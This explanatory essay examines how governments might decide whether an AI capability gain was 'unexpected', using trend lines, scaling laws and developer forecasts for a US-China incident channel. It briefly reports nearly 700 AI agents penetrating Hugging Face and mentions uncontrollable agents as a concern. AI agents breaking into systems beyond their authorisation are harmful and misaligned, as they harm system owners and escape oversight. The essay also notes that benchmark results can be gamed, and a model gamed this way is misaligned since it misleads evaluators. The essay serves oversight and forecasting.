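# How to judge whether a gain in AI capability was unexpected

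## What "unexpected" means and why governments need a definition

A gain in AI capability is unexpected when a new system outperforms a forecast by more than the margin of error the forecaster allowed. People often use the word more loosely, to say that a model "surprised" its makers or that a score "jumped". That does little harm in a headline, but an official deciding whether a result is surprising enough to warn a rival government about needs a stricter definition.

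That decision may soon fall to officials in Washington and Beijing. On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council published an almost identical sentence with "AI" in place of "SI" (both are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but neither government explained what an incident is.

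### What is known about the channel's triggers

Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The White House then announced the incident channel without defining an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and of exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The notices would be prompt, but Bessent gave no start date or details of how the two sides would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

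Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders want humans involved in any military decision that an AI system makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither summit is publicly known to have produced an agreed list of triggers.

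Specialists have offered guesses. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that one likely trigger is an AI agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent's own examples of possible topics are uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

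People can recognise a break-in or a hospital shutdown without having predicted anything. VOA describes a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was an intrusion regardless of what anyone had expected of the agents. Using a sudden gain in capability as a trigger would allow one government to warn another before any harm occurs. It would also fit Bessent's stated aim to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", since a rival that discovers a leap by itself may suspect the worst. But recognising an unexpected gain requires comparing the result with an expectation, and two governments with different expectations will disagree about whether there was anything to report.

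Secrecy makes the disagreement harder to settle. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. He also thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A notice that a model has beaten expectations is sensitive because it gives a competitor a rough idea of how far ahead the model's maker is. An international referee also looks unlikely. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, has written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". So the governments need a definition that each can apply alone and then explain to the other.

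### The definition

As a formula, the size of a surprise is

surprise = (observed result − expected result) ÷ the forecast's margin of error

The expected result together with its margin is the *baseline*. A gain is unexpected when the surprise is greater than 1, meaning that the result exceeds the expected one by more than the margin. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will score 60 on a test, give or take 5, and it scores 70. The surprise is (70 − 60) ÷ 5 = 2. If a second forecaster also predicts 60 but is less sure and gives a margin of 15, the surprise is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.7, and the same gain is not unexpected.

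Forecasters can therefore avoid surprise by stating very wide margins, and overconfident ones will be surprised too often because their margins are too narrow. The usual remedy is to state the margin as a range that should contain the result a fixed share of the time, such as nine times in ten, and then check over many forecasts whether it does. The observed score also has a margin of error, because running the same test again would give a slightly different score. If the test's margin is 3 points, at the same confidence level as the forecaster's 5 and independent of it, the combined margin is √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8, and the surprise in the example falls from 2 to 1.7.

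### Four choices hidden in the formula

The first step is to choose what to measure. This is usually a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are easy to understand, but their maximum score limits how large a surprise they can show. If forecasters expect 94%, give or take 5 points, even a perfect score gives a surprise of only 1.2 (the 6-point gap divided by 5), however strong the model is.

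A *capability index* avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. A statistical procedure assigns each model an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, then adjusts both until the gaps between them reproduce the scores the models got. Examiners use much the same method to put pupils who sat different exams on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is one example. Its weakness here is that a leap in one field, such as hacking, can disappear in the combined score.

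A *time horizon* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. Testers record how long skilled people need for each task in a set, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate, which tends to fall as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Forecasters usually count horizons in doublings, and using hours instead can change the size of the surprise. For example, a forecast might be 8 hours, with a range from 4 to 16, and the result 24. In doublings, the result is log₂(24 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.6 above the forecast and the upper margin is 1, so the surprise is 1.6. In hours, the result is 16 above the forecast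 and the upper margin is 8, so the surprise is 2.

Developers also have a measure that outsiders seldom see. They build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In *post-training*, further examples, human ratings and rewards for solved tasks turn that predictor into an assistant or an agent. *Log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, is the model's average error at the prediction task, on text that the developer held back from training:

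L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next piece, given the text before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. With base-2 logarithms, L is 3 if the model always gives the right piece a 1 in 8 chance, and 2 if the chance is always 1 in 4. Lower is better. L alone does not show whether the model can pass a chemistry exam or find a flaw in a bank's software, so a company could predict its model's log-perplexity almost exactly and still be surprised by what the model can do.

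Someone also has to decide whose forecast counts, and from what date. A developer who has watched a training run for months knows more than a ministry that reads the launch announcement. The date can matter just as much. Suppose that in January an analyst expects the year's best model to score 60, give or take 5. In June a company releases a model that scores 66, and the analyst raises the year-end forecast to 68, with the same margin. A score of 70 in September is then above the January forecast by twice the margin, but above the June forecast by only 0.4 times the margin. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures whether the year went as expected and the second whether September did. A forecast that nobody wrote down before the result is unreliable for either purpose, because people misremember what they expected once they know what happened. The date of the gain can be uncertain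 too, since testers sometimes discover an ability only after a model's release.

How large a deviation should matter depends on how many false alarms a government will tolerate. Suppose the margins are accurate, so that nine results in ten fall inside them, and the misses fall equally above and below. One result in twenty will then exceed its baseline by more than the margin by chance. An office that checks twenty independent results a year has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%, of finding at least one "unexpected gain" even if all the forecasts were sound. Raising the bar from one margin to two greatly reduces false alarms. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, only about one result in 2,000 would exceed the higher bar by chance. Real forecasts of a fast-moving technology probably go badly wrong more often than a bell curve allows, and the higher bar will miss genuine jumps of moderate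 size. Any *relative trigger*, meaning a rule that calls for a warning when a gain exceeds its baseline by a set amount, involves this trade-off between false alarms and missed jumps.

Test conditions are easy to overlook, but a model's score depends on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, further training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Much of this lies in the *scaffold*, or harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A forecaster might expect a score of 40% from a model that answers once, without tools. If testers let the model run code, check its work and try ten times, it might score 65%. The extra 25 points may come entirely from the set-up, with the model no better than the forecaster thought. Weak elicitation can instead make a result look ordinary by missing a *latent capability*, an ability that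 the trained model has but that no test has yet brought out.

A developer could settle all of this in advance with a forecast. For example, on 1 March it might state that it expects its next model to have a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, with a 90% range of 4 to 16 hours. It would specify the set of tasks, the scaffold and a limit of $100 of computing per task. It would also commit to treating anything above 32 hours as grounds for a warning, which is a surprise of two doublings from the expected 8 hours.

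### Unexpected, fast and dangerous

It is tempting to treat these three words as degrees of the same thing. Some invented cases pull them apart.

If a model's score in school mathematics rises from 20% to 80% in six months, and forecasters had predicted 78%, give or take 5 points, then progress was fast but the surprise was only 0.4 (the 2-point difference divided by the 5-point margin). The gain also poses no danger to anyone.

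Translation into a language with few written records has been improving by one point a year. The forecast for this year is 41%, give or take half a point, and the new model reaches 43%. The gain is slow and harmless, but its surprise is 4 because it exceeds the forecast by two points, which is four times the half-point margin.

A gain in AI capability can be dangerous without being fast or unexpected. For example, a line of models might get slightly better at cyberattacks each year until one can break into a hospital's network without human help, in the same quarter that forecasters predicted.

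Officials who reported only surprises would report the translation result but not the hospital case. A relative trigger therefore also needs a condition about the kind of ability involved. Surprise is still useful as a check on preparation. If a company or government has built its safeguards around a forecast range and the result falls far outside it, the safeguards may be wrong for the actual model. This is worth knowing even before anyone has worked out what the model can be used for.

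### Six candidate baselines

None of this settles where the expected result should come from. There are six main answers, one of which does away with expectation altogether.

- The trend line: extend the line through past results to the date of the new model, and take the value of the line as the expected result.
- The developer's own forecast: use what the company that trained the model predicted before the results came in, with the help of private measurements such as log-perplexity.
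- The previous model: choose an earlier or rival system as the *reference model* and ask how far the new one exceeds it.
- What other states expected: ask whether the result would surprise a foreign government, which may know only the *public frontier* (the best results of models whose existence and scores are public) and not the *internal frontier* of models that developers have built but not released.
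- Expert panels and prediction platforms: pool the forecasts that specialists, or any members of the public who care to take part, recorded before the result.
- Fixed danger thresholds: ignore forecasts, define a dangerous level of ability in advance as a *capability threshold*, and warn when a model first reaches it.

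## The case for the trend line

The simplest of the six baselines is a trend line, which extends past results to the date of the new model. Two governments that do not trust each other can both use it because neither has to rely on the other's claims. The scores are public, so officials in Beijing and Washington who apply the same procedure to the same scores will get the same expected result and margin of error, without sharing secrets. The forecast also does not come from a party with an interest in the result, such as a company selling a model or a ministry monitoring a rival.

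Three organisations do most of the measuring. Epoch AI lets anyone download the data behind the trend in its index, the ECI. METR, a non-profit research group, measures time horizons, mostly on software tasks. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, links to the raw data and the analysis code. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also fitted its own trend to METR's software results and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, a kind of check that outsiders can't run on a company's private forecast.

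The ECI is not fully independent of the developers whose models it rates. Google DeepMind, one of those developers, funded the research behind the index and employs two of its five authors. All thirteen models that set the index's records between September 2024 and June 2026 came from American-owned developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic). A Chinese official might well want to rerun the numbers before relying on them, and the published code and data make that possible.

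### How many benchmarks become one score

The examiners' method behind capability indexes is called *item response theory*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI by treating each benchmark as if it were one question with a percentage score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. It is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

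For example, OpenAI's original GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60, and its GPT-5 has 2.65. On an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%, so the test barely separates them. On an imaginary harder benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 4, it predicts 3% and 65%. Ho and colleagues started with only the scores, 1,324 of them from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the total squared error.

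The ECI's zero and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The index sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The formula doesn't use dates, yet the best models' scores rise along a nearly straight line over time. This regularity is the main reason to think that extending the line has any value.

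The single score does hide some differences. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. They also fitted average scores, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence without adding information.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection, that the spacing of the scale comes from the model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. Ten points at the top may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points lower down. Converting points into months avoids part of this problem, since the question becomes when the best AI models were due to reach a score. But for any date after the last record, the answer still assumes that progress stays linear on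 this particular scale.

### Computing months ahead of trend

Epoch AI first picks out the models that had the highest ECI score of any model when they were released. Leaving out the rest stops a flood of small, cheap models from dragging the line down. It then fits

expected score = a + b × t

where t is the date in years and b is the slope in points a year. The computer chooses a and b to make the squared vertical distances between the line and the models as small as possible. The distance of a new model from the line, in time, is

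months ahead = 12 × (observed score − expected score) ÷ b

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is a good test of the trend line because Epoch AI scored it at 167, the highest score up to then. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025, 392 days (1.073 years) earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put the slope since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, which gives an expected score of 150 + 15 × 1.073 ≈ 166.1. Astra scored 0.9 points above that, which at 1.25 points a month put it about 0.7 months ahead of trend.

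Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a slightly lower slope of 14 points a year. That lowers the expected score to 165.0 and increases Astra's lead to 1.7 months. The lead grows both because the gap in points is wider and because each point corresponds to more time.

Both calculations start from a single model, which is risky because that model may be off the trend line. GPT-5 happened to fall almost exactly on the line, but GPT-5 Pro scored only 150.29 two months later. Starting from GPT-5 Pro and adding 15 points a year would put Astra two and a half months ahead. The fitted line gives a safer estimate. Its value on the day of Astra's release was 165.29, which puts Astra about a month and a half ahead.

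To estimate the margin around the fitted line, Epoch AI redrew the line 500 times from randomly resampled scores and added the usual scatter of models around each version. This gave a 90% prediction range of 161.99 to 170.83 for the next record-setting model released on 3 September. The upper margin is therefore 5.5 points, and Astra's surprise, as defined earlier, is 1.7 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 0.3. A model released that day would have had to be nearly five months ahead of trend to count as unexpected.

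Small leads also mean little because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results arrive. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September 2026 data, although the model had not changed. At 15 points a year, the difference is worth about three weeks of progress, as much as Astra's lead.

The choice of index can also change whether a gain looks unexpected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.67 on the ECI in April 2026, which put it about five weeks behind the general line. On a separate index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the same model three months ahead, with a 90% range of one to five months. Officials who want warning of dangerous hacking skills would need a trend line for hacking, even though it would be based on fewer tests.

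### Counting progress in doublings

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so a straight line fits their logarithm. The slope becomes a doubling time, and the lead is

days ahead = log₂(observed horizon ÷ expected horizon) × doubling time in days

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. All three are valid, because progress looks faster in the later data, but they differ enough that the choice between them can change whether a gain counts as unexpected.

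Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Its Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The table starts each trend from the earlier model and shows whether the later one was ahead of it.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Expected horizon for Opus 4.5 | Position of its actual 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 157 minutes | 6.6 months ahead |
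| 2023 | 130.8 days | 255 minutes | 1.4 months ahead |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 508 minutes | 1.9 months behind |

METR used Opus 4.5 in estimating all three trends, so the table shows the effect of the start date but does not test a forecast. The measurement is also uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The lower limit is two and a half months behind the 131-day trend, and the upper limit is six and a half months ahead of it. In METR (2026), one of the method's main authors writes that many people overstate its precision.

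Changes in the test can alter the trend even when no new model appears. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, largely because GPT-4's horizons came out shorter on the new tasks and GPT-5's came out longer. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described how correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If only Opus 4.5's horizon were cut by 20%, it would be 256 minutes, almost exactly on the 131-day trend.

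### Detecting a change of speed

A model can sit close to the line while progress as a whole is speeding up. To detect this, analysts fit a line in two pieces that meet at a break:

expected score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is b before the break date t₀ and b + c after it. The computer tries different values of t₀ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. The *slope ratio* is (b + c) ÷ b, so a ratio of 2 means progress doubled in speed at t₀.

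Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024. On their original scale, ability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold for flagging a speed-up was a ratio of 2, so the largest speed-up in the record fell just below it.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. When progress doubled in speed and the data were moderately noisy, the method detected the change within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If progress really accelerates in one year out of ten, and the method catches every case, a 38% false-alarm rate means that fewer than one alarm in four is genuine. They recommend using the method to flag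 cases for further investigation, which seems right, since a slope ratio alone would be a poor reason to contact Beijing.

### Jumps measured in years

The practice of expressing a jump as time is older than the current AI indexes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology to judge how likely one might be in AI. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

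The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. They estimated that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. Computer chess ratings had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, a famously successful neural network, appeared in 2012. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so technology in general probably has fewer.

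Many of the jumps depend on how one draws the trend line. Grace (2020) counted 15 events that clearly broke from the past trend, ten of them by more than a century, and 48 that departed only from the researchers' best guess at it. The most striking example is the *SS Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s. Judged against the same historical records, it was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

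### Can whoever draws the line choose the verdict?

A government could play down a new American model by picking a steep curve, as the *Great Eastern* example suggests, or raise the alarm by picking a shallow one. The ECI allows either choice because Epoch AI fits one line to older models and another to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. The older line rises by only about 6 points a year and reaches roughly 145 when extended to September 2026. Astra's score of 167 is more than three years ahead of that line, but a month and a half ahead of the newer one.

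Slope ratios have the same weakness. The two separate lines rise by 14 and 6 points a year, a ratio of 2.3. That would have been high enough to trigger the alarm, while Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95 was slightly too low.

The usual reply is that the parties can agree on the procedure before they see the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests how to choose a curve without deciding the conclusion in advance. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each one to early data and measuring its errors on later AI models. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their six-month forecasts.

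Separate lines for older models and reasoning models did best on three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons. On the fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Testing on later data can therefore rule out some bad curves, but the parties still have to agree on which of the good ones to use.

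The two governments could adopt today Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, its straight line through the record-setting reasoning models and its 90% interval. The expected score for a model released on 31 December 2026 would then be 169.9, and any score above 176.3 would be unexpected. Neither government could change that threshold after seeing the model.

A rule of this kind would probably have worked the last time the trend broke. By December 2024 the line for older models had reached 134.3, with an upper limit of about 139.2. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, scored 142.67 that month, a surprise of 1.7 and a lead of nearly 16 months. The line includes a few models released after o1, so this is a reconstruction, not a forecast made at the time. Ho and colleagues extended a different line from September 2024 and found that it would have underestimated progress over the following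 year only slightly. Agreeing on a rule stops either government from picking whichever one gives the verdict it wants, but the verdict still depends on the rule they agree on.

Dividing the data at the arrival of reasoning models is sensible, but it assumes that they caused the speed-up, which may be wrong. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that a line fitted in two pieces puts the break in February or March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning model, and that several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster trend. Agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons does not settle the matter, because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where a computer can check the answers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that METR's tasks are tidy, self-contained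 projects with clear criteria for success, unlike most work. The trend lines may therefore forecast progress well only on such tasks.

Fixing the test in advance also gives developers time to train for it. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025, and that the tasks' topics were public. A company could raise its models' measured horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Keeping the tasks secret would make this harder, but it would also remove some of the openness that makes the trend line appealing to suspicious governments.

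The hardest thing to decide in advance is when to redraw the trend line. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A model that kept pace with the second estimate would soon look unexpected against the first. If officials redraw the line after every release, they could record no surprises during a long acceleration, but every new model will eventually look unexpected if they never redraw it. A reasonable compromise is to redraw it on set dates, perhaps once a year, and to discuss any large change in slope in its own right.

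## The case for the developer's own forecast

The argument for giving the developer's surprise more weight than anyone else's is that the developer knows the computing budget, the data and the training methods before the run begins. If the result still beats the developer's forecast, those inputs can't explain the gap, and the people who understand the system best have misjudged what it would do. A trend-line forecast for a given date, by contrast, is the same whether a company spent ten million dollars on its model or a billion. A company that outspends its rivals tenfold may land far above the line and get exactly the result it planned for, while one that spends a tenth of the usual sum may astonish its own engineers by landing on the line, where an outside analyst would see nothing unexpected.

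Outside forecasters have to guess what went into a model. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews its author's earlier forecast that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecast assumed that GPT-4 contained no significant advances in algorithms, and the forecaster could not check this even after the release, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not disclose the model's size, training compute, data or training method. The seven-point miss could mean that GPT-4 was bigger than the forecaster assumed, or that ability grows faster with size than expected. A forecaster inside OpenAI would at least have known the model's size.

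### How small training runs predict a large one

A company can't afford to practise a very large training run, so its engineers train a series of small models by the same method and extend the pattern. The pattern is a *scaling law*:

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

L is the log-perplexity and C is the amount of computing used in training. The constant c is the error that would remain however much computing the company used, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other term, a × C^(−b), is the error that more computing can remove. The constant a sets how large this term is to begin with, and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

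Suppose a company trains three small models, each with ten times the computing of the one before.

| Computing (units) | Log-perplexity | Improvement on the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.42 |

The latest improvement is 0.7 times the one before it. If that ratio holds for each further tenfold increase in computing, the next four improvements will be about 0.29, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.10. A model with a million units of computing, 10,000 times as many as the largest of the three, should then reach about 1.24. Subtracting all later improvements as well gives a floor of 1.00. In this example, b is about 0.155, which is realistic because a survey of published scaling laws in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes an exponent of about 0.154 for the part of the error above the floor.

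The same survey finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early example, reports 0.054, which means that ten times the computing cuts the whole error by about 12%. Leaving out the floor can greatly distort a forecast that covers a large increase in computing. In the invented example, the last tenfold increase multiplied the error by 0.825 (1.98 ÷ 2.40). Applying that factor four more times gives a forecast of 0.92, which is below the floor. The model's actual error is 1.24, so the company would think something had gone wrong with a run that had gone well.

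Developers also have to choose which small runs to use. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted law varies with the range of compute and the set of runs used to fit it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* warns that, far beyond the sizes it studied, its law for compute contradicts its law for data, so at least one of them must fail before that point. The location of that point depends heavily on the exact exponents.

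### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known public test of the method is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, and without using any results from the run, OpenAI predicted the model's final log-perplexity on the company's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reported that the prediction was very accurate.

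OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. This time the small models had used up to a thousandth of the computing. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. Taking logarithms turns what looks like a leap into a steady decline. Imagine a problem that a small model solves in 10% of attempts, so that −log(0.10) is 2.30. If every tenfold increase in computing halves that number, the pass rate goes from 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. Someone who saw only the small model and the one with a thousand times more computing would call it a jump, but the formula would have predicted it.

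OpenAI registered these forecasts before training ended. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. The forecasts were accurate or nearly accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The company left out the 15 hardest problems. A pass rate near zero is difficult or impossible to estimate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve. This is a serious gap for a warning system, because governments would most want to hear about abilities that no smaller model has shown.

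Another miss involved Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can tell a wise bet from a lucky one. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cited this as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict. It also said it would register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

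However, the published record lacks some of the information needed to judge whether GPT-4 was an unexpected gain. OpenAI gave no margins of error with its forecasts, so nobody can use them to calculate how surprising the results were. It also published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders have to take the company's word for when it made the forecasts.

### Why an accurate forecast can miss an ability

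A year before GPT-4, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers should expect this mixture of success and failure. They compared it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. Log-perplexity is an average over a very wide variety of text, and three-digit addition makes up so little of that text that a model can get much better at it without noticeably changing the average.

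Their example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Similarly, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, but the full model of 280 billion scored 60%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later found that scores on some tasks start to improve only after log-perplexity falls below a certain level. A developer can't work out that level from the scaling law.

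Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that developers can't forecast results on tests they haven't thought of. The makers of a video game called AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found ways to make it discuss any subject. A forecast of its storytelling would not have covered that. Without a forecast, there is no baseline, so a developer may be astonished by an ability but can't measure how unexpected it was.

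Companies can now predict some of the behavior that users will elicit from a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the results of 900 test queries to estimate the worst result among 90,000. Their estimates of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Such estimates are useful for planning safeguards, but the margin is wide. A forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method also extrapolates to more queries of the same kind, so it can't predict kinds of use missing from the sample.

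### Forecasting a run that has already started

A developer can revise its forecast as training proceeds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well this works on 682 real training runs whose records were public. They showed a forecaster the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, a description and the training code, and asked for the rest of the curve. The forecasters included eleven language models and several statistical methods. They had to beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that the curve stays at its last observed value:

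skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ error from repeating the last value)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one that does no better than repeating the last value has a skill of 0. (For groups of runs, the researchers averaged the error ratios geometrically.)

Pretraining was fairly predictable. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reached a skill of 0.70, and the best purely statistical method reached 0.66. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model earns rewards for solving tasks, was much harder to predict because its curves are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 and the best statistical method 0.13. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so a company might forecast the pretraining stage of its next model very well and be much less sure of what reinforcement learning will add.

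The results also support the claim that insiders have an advantage. When Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the full curves of three related runs, its error on pretraining and fine-tuning curves fell by 39%. A statistical predictor reached a skill of 0.79 when it had learned from other runs in the same experiment, but only 0.28 when it hadn't. A large developer has thousands of such runs on file that its rivals and regulators lack. Good record-keeping also helps. Claude Opus 5's skill dropped to 0.31 on runs that volunteers had logged sparsely.

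Knowing about a change of method can help a forecaster more than watching the training curve. In one experiment, researchers trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, two language models correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time.

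No forecaster did better than repeating the last value at predicting a single AI agent's progress on a research problem. An agent's progress stays flat for long stretches between jumps, and the language models kept predicting jumps that didn't happen. The models did better at predicting the typical final score across all runs on a problem, with a skill of about 0.33. If companies hand more of their research to agents, they may be able to forecast how the average project will go without knowing which one will produce a breakthrough.

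A government needs a forecast of what the finished model can do, but these curves measure only error or reward during training. Predicting the last four-fifths of a run is also easier than predicting a model 10,000 times larger than any yet built by the same method.

### What developers tell regulators and the public

Some companies have already agreed to forecast dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. For each risk, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached.

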